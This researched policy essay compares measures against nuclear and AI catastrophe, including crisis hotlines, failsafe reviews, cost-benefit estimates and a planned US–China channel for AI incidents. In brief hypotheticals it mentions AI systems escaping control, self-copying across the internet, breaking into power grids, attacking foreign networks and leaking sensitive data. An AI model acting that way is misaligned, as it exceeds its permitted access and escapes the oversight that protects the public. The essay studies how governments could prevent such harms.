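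Suppose two rivals will have 12 serious crises over twenty years, each with a 0.5% chance of nuclear war. The total risk is about 6%. A crisis line that makes each crisis a quarter less dangerous (a relative risk of 0.75) lowers the total to about 4.5%. But if leaders feel safer and provoke a third more crises, 16 instead of 12, the total returns to about 6%. Gentzel gives historical cases of this kind of compensation but doesn't estimate its size, so it is hard to say how often it would be this strong.

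One-sided changes to arsenals are especially prone to reducing one risk while raising another. If the United States scrapped all its nuclear weapons overnight, a nuclear war might be less destructive, but Gentzel and Southey think the overall risk of global war would probably rise. Doubling the US arsenal in response to China's build-up might strengthen deterrence, but it would also make a war more destructive and encourage further arms racing. They see no clear reason to expect the benefit to outweigh the harm.

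Measures that give neither side a bargaining advantage are less exposed to compensation, because a rival has less reason to react. If the United States repairs a fault in its warning software, Russia gains no new opportunity and may never hear about the repair. Gentzel thinks a government can most easily prevent compensation inside its own forces, by securing command and control against rogue insiders. Failsafe reviews provide much of this security.

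Other modest measures could still increase risk. Gentzel notes that China has opposed some risk-reduction measures because it believes they make provocative behaviour safer. A crisis line, for example, could make American commanders more willing to operate close to Chinese forces. Inspections and data exchanges could endanger a state with a small arsenal, which relies more on secrecy to protect its weapons from a first strike. An AI developer might respond to a clean external audit by releasing its model sooner or cutting back its own tests.

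Eagerness to reduce risk can also weaken a negotiator. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate deep cuts in intermediate-range missiles, while threatening to deploy more capable missiles of its own if the talks failed. The two sides did not reach a treaty until four years after NATO's missiles arrived in Europe. Gentzel thinks it plausible that Soviet leaders delayed because they hoped Western peace groups would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. Soviet and East German intelligence spent heavily to influence those groups.

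### Layers of protection

Safeguards that fail independently are much stronger together than alone. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Mediocre measures are therefore more useful than they look, since a fourth independent safeguard that worked only half the time would still halve the remaining risk.

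A shared cause of failure undoes most of this benefit. Suppose a power cut disables all three safeguards at once 1% of the time. Even if each safeguard still fails only 10% of the time overall, the chance that all three fail together rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same power supply would barely help.

Safeguards often share an unintended weakness. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented Congress with the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator she chairs. About two minutes before the collision, a controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. Poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", from which the crew would have known that the airliner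 was turning towards a different runway. They replied that they had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.

The controller was doing two jobs and handling up to 12 aircraft. When an automatic alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the airliner, and they again said yes. He told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked part of the instruction. The pilots' eyesight and the controller's supervision were supposed to be separate safeguards, but the controller was relying on what the pilots said they could see, so both would fail if the pilots were looking at the wrong aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the airliner's collision-avoidance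 system worked as designed, but its design stops it from telling pilots how to manoeuvre at such a low altitude.

The same reasoning applies to AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven ways such techniques can fail. If every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. A safety institute that only reruns a developer's tests will probably miss whatever the developer missed, so an institute that designs its own tests is more useful. A government choosing its next measure should look for one that fails for different reasons than its existing ones, even if that measure is weaker on its own. A failsafe review and a crisis line make a fairly good pair in this respect, although one cyberattack could conceivably disable both a warning system and the line leaders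 would use to check its alarms.

### Agreement across outlooks

Some people who worry about AI want an indefinite international pause, while others want the United States to speed up and beat China. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (July 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for measures that would help, or at least be roughly neutral, according to many of these views. He then favoured those that were neglected relative to their potential. His 11 priorities include independent testing of the latest models, tracking of computing power, emergency plans with an off-switch, and better protection against the theft of models.

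Rival camps can support independent testing, for example, without first settling their wider argument, because the results are useful to both. Supporters of a pause need evidence about when AI has become too dangerous, and people who want America to win a race need to know how capable the competing models are.

But looking for agreement does not always lead to modest measures. Todd's list also includes preparing for an international slowdown and working towards a treaty to share the benefits of AI. He looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, so officials or companies outside that group might object to measures on the list. He warns that every measure on it could make things worse.

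The nuclear survey tests agreement more directly. Williams and colleagues asked respondents whether deterrence was robust or inherently fragile, and whether leaders could prevent escalation after a first nuclear strike. People on opposite sides of these questions did not differ significantly in how much they expected the policies to reduce risk, but they did rank some policies differently. Superforecasters who considered deterrence fragile gave the crisis network an average rank of 1.7 out of nine policies, compared with 3.5 among those who considered it robust. The sample was small, but even the second group ranked the network fairly high.

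Uncertainty also favours measures that help when they only partly succeed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues this in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), which distinguishes a playbook from a plan. A plan fails unless several things go right, while a playbook is a set of separate moves, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well. A plan with five essential steps, each with an independent even chance of success, works only about 3% of the time. With a playbook of five moves, one or two successes still do some good.

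One of Karnofsky's examples is a voluntary safety standard. Companies agree not to release a model that could copy itself and survive on its own across the internet, unless they have strong assurances that it is secure and behaves as intended. A company could choose a lenient auditor, or abandon the standard with no penalty beyond having to admit it. Karnofsky still expects the standard to change behaviour, because companies care about bad publicity and unhappy employees. Governments might also copy the standard into law later. He acknowledges a serious risk that the standard would slow careful companies while careless ones overtake them.

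Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comment Karnofsky quotes, points out that partial success may achieve less with AI than with other technologies. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut their use by more than half, and the countries that kept using them did not take over the world's industry or food supply. But if effective computing power for AI grows fourfold each year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources can match their current position within two years, so an AI standard that a few developers ignore may delay the danger by only months. Shulman thinks the delay is worthwhile if researchers use it to make AI safer. Partial measures therefore look better against dangers that come from the few leading developers than against dangers that any determined developer could soon create.

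Another of Karnofsky's measures, and the one he considers riskiest, is supporting a successful but careful AI company. It also deserves extra scrutiny because his wife, as he discloses, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

### Cost and benefit

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention. Longtermists often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept, so they base their own case on the interests of people alive today.

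One analysis assumes that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 180,000 American lives in expectation.

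To put a price on the package's benefits, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which government agencies estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, preventing one expected death among them is worth $7 million. At that value, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefits only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

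The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for it. The package would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points more realistic. With that figure and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

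Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package is for pandemic defence. Nuclear and AI measures account for no more than $20 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise. On their cautious assumptions, those measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the probability of catastrophe by only about 0.003 percentage points. That is a small reduction to require, as long as the measures do not increase the risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures. One proposal they cite is to take American missiles off hair-trigger alert, the kind of change the Obama administration rejected.

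The 2024 survey allows a similar calculation for a $500 million grant to promote the crisis network, assuming that a catastrophe kills exactly 10 million people. The first two rows use each group's median answers. The third uses the 25th percentile of experts' estimates of the risk reduction, 0.02 points, and keeps the 10-point rise in the chance of adoption.

| Estimates used | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per American life, if 4% of victims are American |
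|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians | 8,500 | $59,000 | $1.5 million |
| Superforecasters' medians | 800 | $625,000 | $15.6 million |
| Experts' low estimate of risk reduction | 200 | $2.5 million | $62.5 million |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, a figure the department adjusts for prices and incomes. If every life in the world counts equally, the grant passes in all three rows. If only American lives count, and Americans die in proportion to their 4% share of the world's population, it passes only on the experts' medians. Americans' share of the deaths could be much higher in a war between the United States and Russia.

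Not all agencies use such values. In *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, Reilly (2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had completed a rule without putting a dollar value on its expected health benefits.

These costs could be far too low, because the grant pays for promoting the network and governments would then have to pay to build and run it. The table also does not discount the benefits, which would arrive over two decades. But the costs could instead be far too high, because a large nuclear war could kill many times more than 10 million people.

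The probabilities are even less certain. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. A break-even figure is therefore more useful than a cost per life. At $14.2 million per life, the grant breaks even if it saves about 35 lives in expectation, which requires reducing the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million by only 0.00035 percentage points. Someone who distrusts the survey can still judge whether the grant would achieve that reduction.

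### Small steps in airline safety

Airline safety is the best-known example of many small measures adding up. In 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the American aviation accident rate by 80% within ten years. The GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, estimated that if the fatal accident rate did not fall, growth in flying could bring fatal commercial accidents to nine a year by 2007.

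Also in 1997, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed a joint safety team, whose members later adopted more than 100 safety improvements. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. Over the twenty years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers fell 95%.

Many of the improvements were small repairs. Cockpit terrain warnings sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were starting to pay less attention to them. The safety team used shared flight data to find out why and reduced the false warnings. In 2017 a crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it voluntarily. The investigation found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, an outage that could have led other crews to make the same mistake.

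The safety team does not deserve all the credit for the improvement, which the FAA also attributes to new aircraft and regulations. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half in each decade for five decades. That trend alone would produce a 75% fall over twenty years. The choice of years also matters, because one crash can dominate an annual total. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on American carriers in 1996, one in 1998, 531 in 2001 and none in 2002.

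A more basic problem with comparing nuclear weapons to aviation is that airlines learn from frequent incidents, most of which kill nobody. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB found 15,214 close-proximity events between helicopters and commercial aircraft near a single Washington airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The Future of Life Institute lists 24 nuclear close calls over sixty years. An airline can make a change and see within months whether incidents become rarer, but a nuclear command would have to wait decades. Nuclear-armed states also rely on the danger of war to deter each other, while airlines get no such benefit from the danger of a crash.

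Having plenty of data does not guarantee action. The NTSB concluded that, before the 2025 collision, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse them well enough or act in time.

AI is closer to aviation in this respect, because developers can observe many small failures and test changes quickly. What they learn will apply to catastrophes only if the small failures have similar causes to the catastrophic ones. That seems more likely for misuse, where a blocked cyberattack may resemble a successful one, than for a loss of human control, which may depend on abilities that earlier models lacked.

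### A preference for what is easy to fund

Analysts may also favour modest measures because they are easy to describe and pay for. Survey respondents have to understand a policy from a few paragraphs, and a grant-maker needs a project with a budget. The 2024 survey, which Open Philanthropy supported, included a question about a $500 million grant. That question suits a donor, but a head of government might ask a different one.

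Much of the lead that failsafe reviews have over a ratified test ban in the survey's funding ranking comes from feasibility. When experts ranked the policies by what they would most like to see in place, 50% put the reviews in their top three and 41% put the test ban there. When they ranked them for funding, and also had to consider the chance of adoption, the reviews rose to 61% and the test ban fell to 28%.

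Gentzel gives a reason to think governments overlook some cheap, useful measures. News, budgets and elections distort governments' attention, and analysis paid for by the defence industry tends to favour profitable projects and jobs in many congressional districts. Independent donors can look for measures that these institutions miss, although donors also have their own reasons to prefer some projects over others.

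A fair comparison would also need estimates for ambitious measures, which the 2024 survey mostly left out. By the experts' figures, the $500 million grant would raise the crisis network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, and the network would cut the risk by a quarter, so the grant would cut the risk by about 2.5% in expectation. A measure that would cut the risk by 90% would do equally well if the same money raised its chance of adoption by 2.8 points. That seems far too optimistic for the abolition of nuclear weapons, but perhaps not for something less drastic, since the median expert thought $500 million would raise the test ban's chance of ratification by 3.5 points.

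## Setting up crisis communication between governments

The crisis communications network that experts rated highly in the 2024 survey does not exist yet. Today's crisis lines mostly connect only two capitals each and might fail during a war, and some calls have gone unanswered.

### What a crisis line is for

Leaders can use a crisis line to manage a crisis before fighting starts, to keep a war limited, or to end it. Founders Pledge treats crisis management separately from the two wartime uses because leaders have many other ways to reach each other in peacetime. An ambassador can deliver a letter, and a minister can call a counterpart's mobile phone, but those channels may be gone during a nuclear war.

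The argument for talking in wartime comes from Schelling, who in 1958 proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. He distinguished explicit bargaining, in which the two sides exchange offers, from tacit bargaining, in which they cannot communicate properly and must interpret each other's actions.

People can coordinate without speaking if one option stands out. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, and many chose Grand Central station. Enemies can settle on a limit in a similar way, such as stopping at a river or a border, or using no nuclear weapons at all. Once several nuclear weapons have exploded, there may be no obvious limit left, because a fifth explosion is not very different from a fourth.

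Suppose one state has destroyed two of its enemy's air bases and lost one of its own, and both states would now rather stop. The enemy may strike one more base to make the losses equal. The first state cannot tell whether this strike is the last or the start of a larger attack, and it may prepare for a larger attack. If the two governments can communicate, one could propose a time for both sides to cease fire. States that bargain explicitly can therefore find stopping points that they would miss by bargaining tacitly.

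Schelling did not think good communications are always an advantage, since a threat has no force against someone who cannot receive it. Leaders might also be more careful about starting a war if they doubt they could talk their way out of it. Because of this possibility, Founders Pledge says it is unsure whether hotlines reduce or increase the risk of escalation.

### Who may call, and over what medium

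During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a way out. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a Western Union messenger to carry its telegrams to the telegraph office, and its ambassador later recalled that the staff could only pray he would not stop on the way. Khrushchev once replied to President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow, but making an offer publicly makes it harder to amend or withdraw.

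The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. They intended it for their heads of government, but the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the United States did not extend the link to the White House until 1967. Other hotlines connect defence ministries or military commanders, who can deal with a collision at sea without involving a president.

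A line between leaders carries the most authority, but leaders sometimes show displeasure by refusing to speak to each other, and using the hotline would undercut that message. During these periods, mid-level officials who know their counterparts can still explain what a president meant in a speech. Governments therefore have good reason to set up lines at several levels, and philanthropists can help by funding meetings where such officials get to know each other.

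The Moscow link was originally a teleprinter circuit, though it is often imagined as a red telephone. Its designers thought that live conversation through interpreters would produce more mistakes and more heated exchanges. With text, each side can write in its own language and take time over a reply. The two governments later moved the link to satellites and added fax and then email.

Ordinary phones are now quick and encrypted apps are fairly secure, so speed is no longer the hotline's main advantage. Even during the Cold War, the superpowers sometimes used the hotline when they had faster channels. Scholars suggest they did so because it showed that a message was urgent and that its sender wanted to cooperate. If that is right, a government should keep routine business off its leaders' hotline.

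### What should prompt a message

The 1963 agreement set up the link for emergencies and left each side to decide what counted as one. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

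Written triggers like these make it easier to call. An officer who reports an accident is following an agreement, so the report looks less like an admission of weakness. The other side can also treat a failure to report as a breach of the agreement.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement shows how rules can prevent some emergencies. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships shadowing others must keep clear of their manoeuvres, and commanders use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and the two navies meet each year to review them.

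American officials have credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. Relations between the superpowers were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not be the only cause. It did not settle whether American warships had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. The governments still disagreed about this in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

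The annual review is probably as important as the rules. A captain who behaves recklessly can expect the other navy to present charts and photographs of the incident at a meeting of professional sailors, whatever the two governments are saying about each other in public.

### Who must answer, and how quickly

A crisis message needs one deadline for acknowledgement and a later one for the reply. A duty officer can confirm within minutes that the message has arrived and is readable, but a leader may need hours to find out what happened and consult advisers. Without an acknowledgement, the sender cannot tell whether the leader is still deciding how to respond or the line has failed.

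The American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres are the best model of a channel that is always staffed. They opened in 1988, the American centre in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Officers at the American centre work around the clock, translating incoming messages and passing them to the agencies that need them. Most notices follow a fixed format, so an officer can quickly see whether anything is missing. The officers do not negotiate, and leaders talk to each other over the hotline instead.

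Regular traffic keeps a crisis channel in working order, because staff notice outages quickly and get used to handling the other side's messages. It also makes the channel easier to extend. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for warnings about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to complain to Moscow about interference in the American election, without having to set up a new line or explain who would staff it.

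Lines that carry few real messages need frequent tests. Operators of the Moscow link have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour, often using passages from literature so that nobody mistakes a test for a real message. These tests check the equipment and the operators, but they cannot show whether a leader will respond.

Suppose a hotline's equipment works in 95% of crises, and someone with authority answers half of the calls that get through. The governments then reach each other in 47.5% of crises. Equipment that works 99% of the time would raise this to only 49.5%, whereas persuading leaders to answer 70% of calls would raise it to 66.5%. A government whose calls go unanswered should therefore run exercises with senior officials before it buys new hardware.

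### Whether the line survives an attack

In 1965 a Finnish farmer accidentally ploughed through the cable that carried the Moscow link. A nuclear war would threaten the link much more seriously, because its terminals are in or near capitals that an enemy might attack, and satellites and ground stations could fail too. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can disable electronics over a wide area, and a cyberattack could do similar damage.

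Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, concluded in 1991 that the link's designers had not built it to work in wartime. He found it ironic that the link was most likely to fail when most of the potential deaths were still to come. Governments keep the technical details secret, so his assessment may be out of date.

A natural event can also disable communications and cause a misunderstanding at the same time. In 1967 a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars, and officers suspected that the Soviet Union had jammed them before an attack. The US Air Force prepared bombers for take-off before its solar forecasters explained what had happened. If the storm had also disabled the hotline, the two governments could not have used it to clear up the mistake.

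Through its CATALINK project, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, aims to build a resilient global network for such conditions. The designers want governments to be able to connect it to their nuclear command systems and use it for talks among several states. They also intend it for other disasters, such as a pandemic or a meltdown at a nuclear power plant. It would come closer than any existing hotline to the network in the 2024 survey, but only if governments agreed to install it.

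Getting governments to agree on a crisis line may be harder than building one. A state would have to trust equipment its rivals had helped choose, and it might have to admit that its own command system was vulnerable. Governments have also rarely upgraded their lines. Founders Pledge counted three publicly known upgrades of the Moscow link in its first 59 years, or about a 5% chance per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is about 40%.

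Founders Pledge used a rough calculation to show why a hardened line might still be worthwhile. It assumed a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. Four in five of these wars would stay limited and kill 1 million people, while one in five would escalate to all-out war and kill 1 billion. If a hardened line prevented one in every 1,000 escalations, the chance that a war escalated would fall from 20% to 19.98%. Multiplying the 1% annual chance of war by this 0.02-percentage-point reduction and by the roughly 1 billion extra deaths from escalation gives an expected saving of about 2,000 lives per year.

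The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption that Founders Pledge deliberately set very low. The result shows how much of a hotline's potential value comes from limiting the worst wars. It is not evidence that a hardened line would have even this small effect, and it leaves out the possibility that uncertainty about communications deters leaders from starting a war.

### The record since 1963

The best-documented use of the Moscow hotline came during the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Both superpowers had client states in the war, and their hotline messages have since been declassified. Founders Pledge classed 85.7% of the messages as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages fit counts of 18, 1 and 2 out of 21 messages.

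Counting messages gives a threat the same weight as a polite acknowledgement. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Lyndon Johnson of possible military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Ball thought the exchange of concerns and reassurances that day may have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers. A later historian, Miller, concluded that the hotline had intensified the crisis at a critical moment. Both could be partly right, since a threat can raise tension and also make clear where the other side needs to stop.

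The most impressive success story is poorly documented. On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went astray and crashed in Finland. According to Ball, Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake and that the missile appeared to be heading for Hamburg. Hotlines are meant for such messages, but his account seems to rest on a British tabloid report, and Founders Pledge found little other evidence for it.

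In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. Neither side is known to have used the hotline during the exercise. Western leaders had not noticed the misunderstanding, so they could not correct it, and Soviet leaders who expected a surprise attack had little reason to call the suspected attacker. Advance notice of the exercise, with an explanation of its unusual features, might have helped more than the hotline.

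Crisis communication failed more directly in the Hainan Island incident of April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which then made an emergency landing on the island. The two countries had agreed on a presidential link a few years earlier, but Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. Richard Armitage, then US deputy secretary of state, complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. Two decades later Kurt Campbell, a senior official in the Biden administration, said that earlier hotlines to China had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

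Chinese officials may have wanted to establish the facts or agree on a position before responding. They may also have seen silence as a way to gain an advantage. An acknowledgement and a promise to call back would help if officials need time, but better equipment will not change much if they are staying silent to put pressure on the caller.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan is said to have prepared a retaliatory strike, but reportedly nobody used the hotline between the two countries. A 2005 agreement requires each country to give the other advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. A duty to report any accidental launch across the border would have filled this gap.

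### What the record cannot tell us

These cases do not give a success rate, because the governments have never released a full list of the occasions when they used the Moscow link. They may have kept some successes secret, as well as some calls that went badly. Caspar Weinberger, US defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, called the hotline invaluable in major crises, but outsiders cannot check most of the cases he may have had in mind.

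Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the line. Johnson and Kosygin might have reached each other through their embassies in 1967, or they might have misjudged each other badly. Countries with better relations may also be more likely both to set up a hotline and to settle crises peacefully. The absence of another Cuban missile crisis since 1963 is therefore weak evidence for hotlines. The unanswered calls show that a line can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it would help if leaders answered.

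Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. Founders Pledge proposes wargames in which researchers randomly give some teams a hotline and leave others to interpret their opponents' moves without one, then compare how often the crises escalate. It estimates that a game with 100 to 200 participants would cost $25,000 to $50,000. At the higher price, $10 million would pay for 200 games. Players know that nobody will die, so the results would not transfer directly to real leaders, but the games could still show whether a hotline tends to calm people or gives them another way to make threats.

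Founders Pledge gives new hotlines a low priority, even though the surveyed experts thought a network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. They differ mostly because the experts were judging a complete network, assuming every nuclear-armed state had joined, while Founders Pledge was asking what a donor would gain from one more line. The United States already has lines to Russia and China, and India has lines to Pakistan and China. A line between Britain and Israel would add little.

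Someone who pictures Beijing joining a network and regularly testing it will probably also picture Beijing answering in a crisis. So the experts' 25% is best read as the value of a network that leaders actually use. Founders Pledge doubts that they would use it, so it prefers to fund research and unofficial US–China talks on why calls go unanswered. It also sees a case for work on hardened lines, once there is better evidence that hotlines help.

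### The US–China channel for AI incidents

An AI incident could cause the same kinds of misunderstanding as a stray missile. An American autonomous vessel might lose contact with its operators in the South China Sea and head towards Chinese warships. Or an AI system in a third country might start making money on stock markets and trying to break into power grids, leaving Washington and Beijing only minutes to compare what they know.

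On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion left out American export controls on chips. That probably made agreement easier. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes the September talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

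Both governments announced an agreement on the channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which use different terms. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government referred to AI incidents, as did the state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is harmless if both terms mean the same thing, but it would matter if one side later argued that the channel did not cover a fairly ordinary system.

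The United States and China agreed to build a channel but left much of its design for later. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A week later, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). On 10 November, he said in a speech that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

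The table compares these public statements with rules that the two governments could adopt, based on what has worked or failed in nuclear channels.

| Design choice | Public position by mid-November 2026 | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call | No named office; Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks | Duty officers at one named centre in each country, who can reach national leaders |
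| Medium | Not specified | Encrypted text in a fixed format, with a voice line as backup |
| Trigger | "Serious incidents" involving either country's models | A short list of cases, plus a right to ask about anything alarming |
| Who answers, and how fast | "Prompt" notice, with no named operator or deadline | Acknowledgement within ten minutes and a first account within an hour |
| Tests | None announced | Daily test messages and a yearly exercise with senior officials |
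| Survival | Not specified | At least one route that does not depend on the public internet |

The November talks in Shenzhen were supposed to take the dialogue further. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that this understanding also had no published rules for carrying it out. Neither government appears to have announced the alert channel's triggers, operators or response times by early December.

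Triggers will be harder to write for AI than for nuclear weapons. A missile launch is a distinct event that radar can often detect, whereas an AI system may misbehave for days before anyone is sure what is happening. Bessent told Axios that the September talks covered AI agents that escape control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. It is unclear whether such a leak would require a notice, or which government would have to send it. Working through real cases like this one would be a good way to draft the list of triggers.

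The government sending the alert may not know much either, because the developer usually has the logs and is likely to notice a problem first. Brown reported that US government reviews of new models were still voluntary. Unless American and Chinese developers quickly tell their own authorities about serious incidents, the duty officers will have little to pass on.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so a dangerous copy could be running in a country outside the channel. Bessent worries that people anywhere in the world can import powerful Chinese models without safeguards. The two governments would need a way to bring in a third country, which a two-way line does not provide.

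An honest alert might also look like a trick. If Washington reported that a runaway American system was attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might suspect that the attack was deliberate and the alert was an excuse. The alert would be more believable if it included technical details that helped Chinese engineers block the system, such as the addresses it was using and the software flaws it was exploiting. Either government might hesitate to share such details, because they could reveal how good its own cyber defences and weapons are.

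The same September summit also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An autonomous vessel that had lost contact could fall under both the AI safety channel and the military one. Officials should decide in advance which line handles such a case, and require whoever receives the first message to alert the operators of the other line. The armed forces could also borrow from the Incidents at Sea Agreement and agree on a signal that marks a drone as out of control.

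The American and Chinese operators will need practice as well as rules. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the institute behind CATALINK, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The planned exchange on testing methods could give the operators some of the same kind of routine traffic that keeps the nuclear centres in practice. An early exercise built around the lost vessel would be cheap and could begin before the two sides agree on a full list of triggers. It would also give each government some idea of whether anyone in the other capital has the authority to answer.

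## Reviewing nuclear systems for accidents and keeping humans in control

A government can review its own nuclear forces for faults without another country's cooperation, which a crisis line requires. American warning systems gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet system gave a false warning of an American attack in 1983. Officers caught the mistake each time, but a good failsafe review might have found some of the underlying weaknesses first.

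### How a failsafe review works

Governments keep most details of their reviews secret, but the basic method is common in safety engineering. Reviewers map the path from the first sensor to the launch order and list the ways each step could fail. They rank those failures, assign someone to fix each of the worst ones, and later check that the fixes work.

The American warning system of 1980 is an example of such a path. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating that year's false alarms for the US Senate. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so the same natural event was unlikely to cause false readings in both. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the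 data and sent the results to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to these command posts.

At the time, officers assessed a warning in up to three successive conference calls. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president would join only at the third stage, a missile attack conference. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

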